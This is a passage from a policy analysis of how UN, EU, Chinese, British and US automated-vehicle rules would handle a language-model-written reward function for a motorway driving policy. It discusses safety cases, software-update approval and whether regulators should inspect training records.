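| Testing | Test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and show that the simulation is credible | Assess the test environments |
| Safety case | Present claims, arguments and evidence, with an independent review | Assess the case and, if it chooses, run confirmatory tests |
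| In-service monitoring | Monitor the cars and report significant safety events | Use the reports for continuing oversight |

The rules contain few fixed tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's co-chair of the drafting group explained in March that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft GTR prescribes no single performance metric.

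The general standard requires the system to drive at least as safely as "a competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, supports the GTR but objects that nobody has defined a measurable baseline for such a driver and that the draft does not specify how many test scenarios are enough. These objections serve the industry's interests, but the motorway team would face both problems. The team's limit of one crash per million kilometres would be its own proposal, and two authorities could reasonably disagree about it.

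GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) reports that the UN forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027. According to the summary, a proposed passage would let manufacturers compare their system with a reference driver or with defined behaviour, or combine approaches, without presuming that one is better. Manufacturers would have to explain their choice, but the passage would not give them a numerical criterion.

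The GTR draft also required that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause collisions". A reward function with a finite collision penalty always allows some risk of collision in exchange for progress. This does not breach the rule, which applies to the car's behaviour, but the team should expect any authority that reads the reward to ask about the trade-off.

### Whether an authority would see the reward

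The public summaries of the UN rules mention no duty to disclose or examine a reward function or training objective. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) lists the main contents of the draft GTR, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the version submitted for the June vote. Neither mentions rewards. A summary can omit a detailed clause, so a manufacturer has to check the full text. For Regulation No. 185, this consists of a main document and a set of amendments (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The drafters did consider AI to some extent, since two industry associations, CLEPA and OICA, submitted *ADS* (2025) to clarify a statement on its use.

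An authority could still learn about the reward function through the safety case. The Alliance warns that safety case documents reveal design choices and the reasons for safety-critical decisions. The size of a collision penalty is one such decision, but the manufacturer largely determines whether the safety case includes it. If the motorway team submits only the behaviour argument, the authority might learn how policy version 2.4 performed but not what training rewarded.

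An audit of the safety management system might go further, because it concerns how the company works. An auditor could ask who reviewed the reward and how many candidate policies the team trained before selecting one, but is unlikely to do so without knowing that these questions matter. GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, on the proposal for a UN working group, says that approval authorities and their technical services "lack a frame of reference" for auditing development with AI.

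The working group's April 2026 catalogue, summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, lists 23 risks and includes model architecture and training as one of five life-cycle stages. Britain proposed adding organisational risks, including poor change management and a lack of independence between development and verification. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence* lists insufficient documentation and traceability among seven risks to the whole system. These categories would justify asking for a record of how a reward function was generated, but the documents describe practices and do not create approval duties.

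They may also help with the language model. Another UN paper on GlobalAutoRegs distinguishes AI that helps to create a regulated system from AI that operates in it. The language model that wrote the motorway reward function belongs in the first group. The reward function itself is easier to overlook because the April draft of the reference document defined AI-based systems as trained networks, and the function is ten lines of ordinary code.

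### Proposals from October 2026

Japan has asked the UN drafting group to consider end-to-end systems. In its paper of 2 October, summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan acknowledges their benefits, such as flexible responses to traffic and less dependence on detailed maps. It is also concerned that people cannot easily see how the single model reaches a decision, reproduce its behaviour, or find the root cause of an accident. Japan wants the group to identify the main issues, discuss whether they call for special requirements, and only then draft amendments.

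The motorway policy raises the same concerns on a smaller scale. Suppose the car follows too closely in rain and hits a lorry. Investigators with only the network may find out what it did, but to find out why, they also need to know that its reward penalised only gaps under one second. Japan's proposal does not yet require disclosure, but a discussion of root causes would be a natural place to add that requirement.

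The Netherlands proposed an AI management system on 22 October. It would sit alongside the existing management systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates, and cover data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring. The reward specification and the generation record would fit under model development and change control. The proposal regulates AI through company processes rather than AI test procedures for individual products. This would give auditors a reason to examine how a reward function was produced, but a company can follow an approved process and still train a dangerous driving policy.

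A British paper from the same month considers separate approval for driving systems that a supplier sells to several carmakers, which would reduce repeated assessments. It warns, however, that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. A carmaker that buys a trained policy this way might never see its reward function, so it should secure access in the purchase contract.

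None of these ideas will change the rules soon. The second phase of UN work officially begins in The Hague on 7 December 2026. GlobalAutoRegs gives January 2028 as the target for intermediate drafts and January 2029 as the deadline for final ones. The group's terms of reference require its proposals to be performance-based and technology-neutral, so a rule specifically about reward functions is unlikely.

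### National and EU rules

China has made its version mandatory. According to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs, GB 44721:2026 applies to new types of level 3 and level 4 vehicles from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. China has said that its rules build on the GTR draft and add more detailed provisions. One of them requires a level 3 car to aim to stop safely at the roadside if the person on board fails to take over, or at least in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The motorway reward penalises waiting on the hard shoulder, so the policy trained on it may have learned not to pull over. A test of the required manoeuvre could expose this fault without anyone reading the reward.

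*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) set the EU's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles. The small-series scheme used with these rules limits each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026) opened the way to unlimited numbers for automated valet parking, where the car parks itself at up to 30 km/h, but not for motorway driving. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to incorporate the UN regulation, which would give the motorway car another route to approval.

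The 2026 amendment also requires manufacturers to make arrangements with any organisation involved in developing the driving system, including service providers where relevant. The wording leaves unclear whether this covers the provider of the hosted language model that wrote the reward. A strict authority could decide that it does, while the manufacturer could reply that the model is a general-purpose tool, like a compiler.

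Like the UN standard, Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses human driving as the benchmark for how a vehicle drives. It requires the government to publish safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act also makes an authorised company responsible for how its vehicles drive themselves.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the government does not approve vehicles before sale. As of May 2026, no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force. The road safety regulator, NHTSA, began updating its voluntary guidance on 31 July 2026, with a year-long comment period. GlobalAutoRegs lists possible chapters for the update on safety cases, verification and work zones. The United States must consider bringing the GTR into national law, or explain in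 writing why it cannot.

The Alliance argues that the GTR's safety case assessment amounts to type approval, which NHTSA has neither the authority nor the facilities to carry out. It would prefer NHTSA to audit documents and focus on monitoring cars after release. An American manufacturer could therefore put a driving policy on the road without a regulator examining its safety case, and the reward function might first be disclosed in a defect investigation or a lawsuit.

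### Retraining as a software update

The update rules become relevant when the team retrains the policy with an edited reward function and wants to install the result. They do not apply to the edit alone. The UN paper that distinguishes the uses of AI treats a retrained system as a new version. The manufacturer has to verify, validate and assess it again, then release it through the controlled process in UN Regulation No. 156.

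Under Regulation No. 156, manufacturers run an audited management system for software updates and check whether an update affects functions that an authority has approved, as a new driving policy clearly does. For version 2.4 of the constructed policy, the team would complete its review and retesting, update the safety case and ask the approval authority whether the change needs an extension or a new approval. It would install the policy only once that is settled.

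Salay and colleagues noted that retraining can produce a network with a very different structure even if it behaves similarly, which makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment when updating the safety case.

A record of the installed software can also fail to show whether the reward has changed. Retraining with the old reward and a new random seed produces new network weights, as does retraining with an edited reward, but only the edit changes the training objective. The team should therefore tell the authority whether the reward specification has changed, even if the update form covers only the software in the vehicle.

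The threshold at which an update needs a new approval is not yet settled. The UN group has listed system updates and their thresholds as work for its second phase. The Dutch proposal would avoid re-approval of model updates and rely on the audited management system instead. This has a safety benefit, because slow approval can leave cars with a known fault on the road. The example fleet needs 150 days to drive three million kilometres, so a full road test of every version would limit updates to about two a year.

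The risk is that a manufacturer treats an edited reward as routine maintenance. A reasonable compromise would let the audited process cover retraining if the reward specification is unchanged and the new policy passes its tests. The manufacturer would have to notify the authority of any edit to the specification. The team would still have to test both kinds of update.

### The case for and against regulating training

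Supporters of outcome-based rules can point out that a car harms road users through its behaviour, whatever its reward. A flawed reward can produce a good policy, as REvolve's best printed function suggests, and a reward that passes every check can produce a dangerous one. An authority that approved rewards might therefore reject good policies and give bad ones undeserved credibility. A legal minimum for the collision penalty would be particularly pointless, because a developer could restore the old trade-off by increasing every other weight in proportion.

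Outcome rules also apply equally to reinforcement learning, other kinds of learning and hand-written code. They require less specialised knowledge from authorities, which matters because the Alliance says no jurisdiction can yet assess safety cases in the depth the GTR calls for.

The EU's valet parking rules show that outcome tests can be specific. One test places the smallest object the car must detect at eight kinds of location, including behind a curve on a ramp, and the car has to stop each time. But driving in a car park at 30 km/h is much simpler than driving on a motorway, where no short list of tests could cover the possible traffic.

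Monitoring can make up for some of this. A European Commission paper summarised on GlobalAutoRegs tested warning measures on driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An authority that monitored following distances might notice the motorway policy's short gaps before they caused many crashes, but only after the cars were in customers' hands.

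The first reason not to ignore training is that an authority can run only a limited number of tests. Suppose the scenario catalogue for the constructed policy has 5,000 entries, and the policy fails 25 of them, all involving hard braking on wet roads. If the authority picks 50 scenarios at random for its confirmatory tests, it has only a 22% chance of picking at least one that the policy fails. An examiner who had read the reward function's time-gap term would ask for a wet-road test straight away.

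An authority also cannot tell from test results how many policies failed before the manufacturer submitted one that passed. It needs the development records to interpret a pass, however well the test measures the car's behaviour.

The Alliance fears that disclosure could lead to leaks of confidential designs and that American courts could use internal safety analyses against manufacturers. The legal risk could also make the records less complete, because an engineer who expects a lawyer to read "this reward accepts a crash every 28 km" may prefer not to write it down, even if the team later fixes the problem or controls it with a safeguard.

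The stronger position is to keep basing approval on behaviour and to require manufacturers to retain the reward specification and generation record for confidential inspection. The authority would use them to choose tests, check how the team selected its policy and investigate accidents, but would not certify the reward as safe. This would add little work for the motorway policy, because a careful team already keeps these records.
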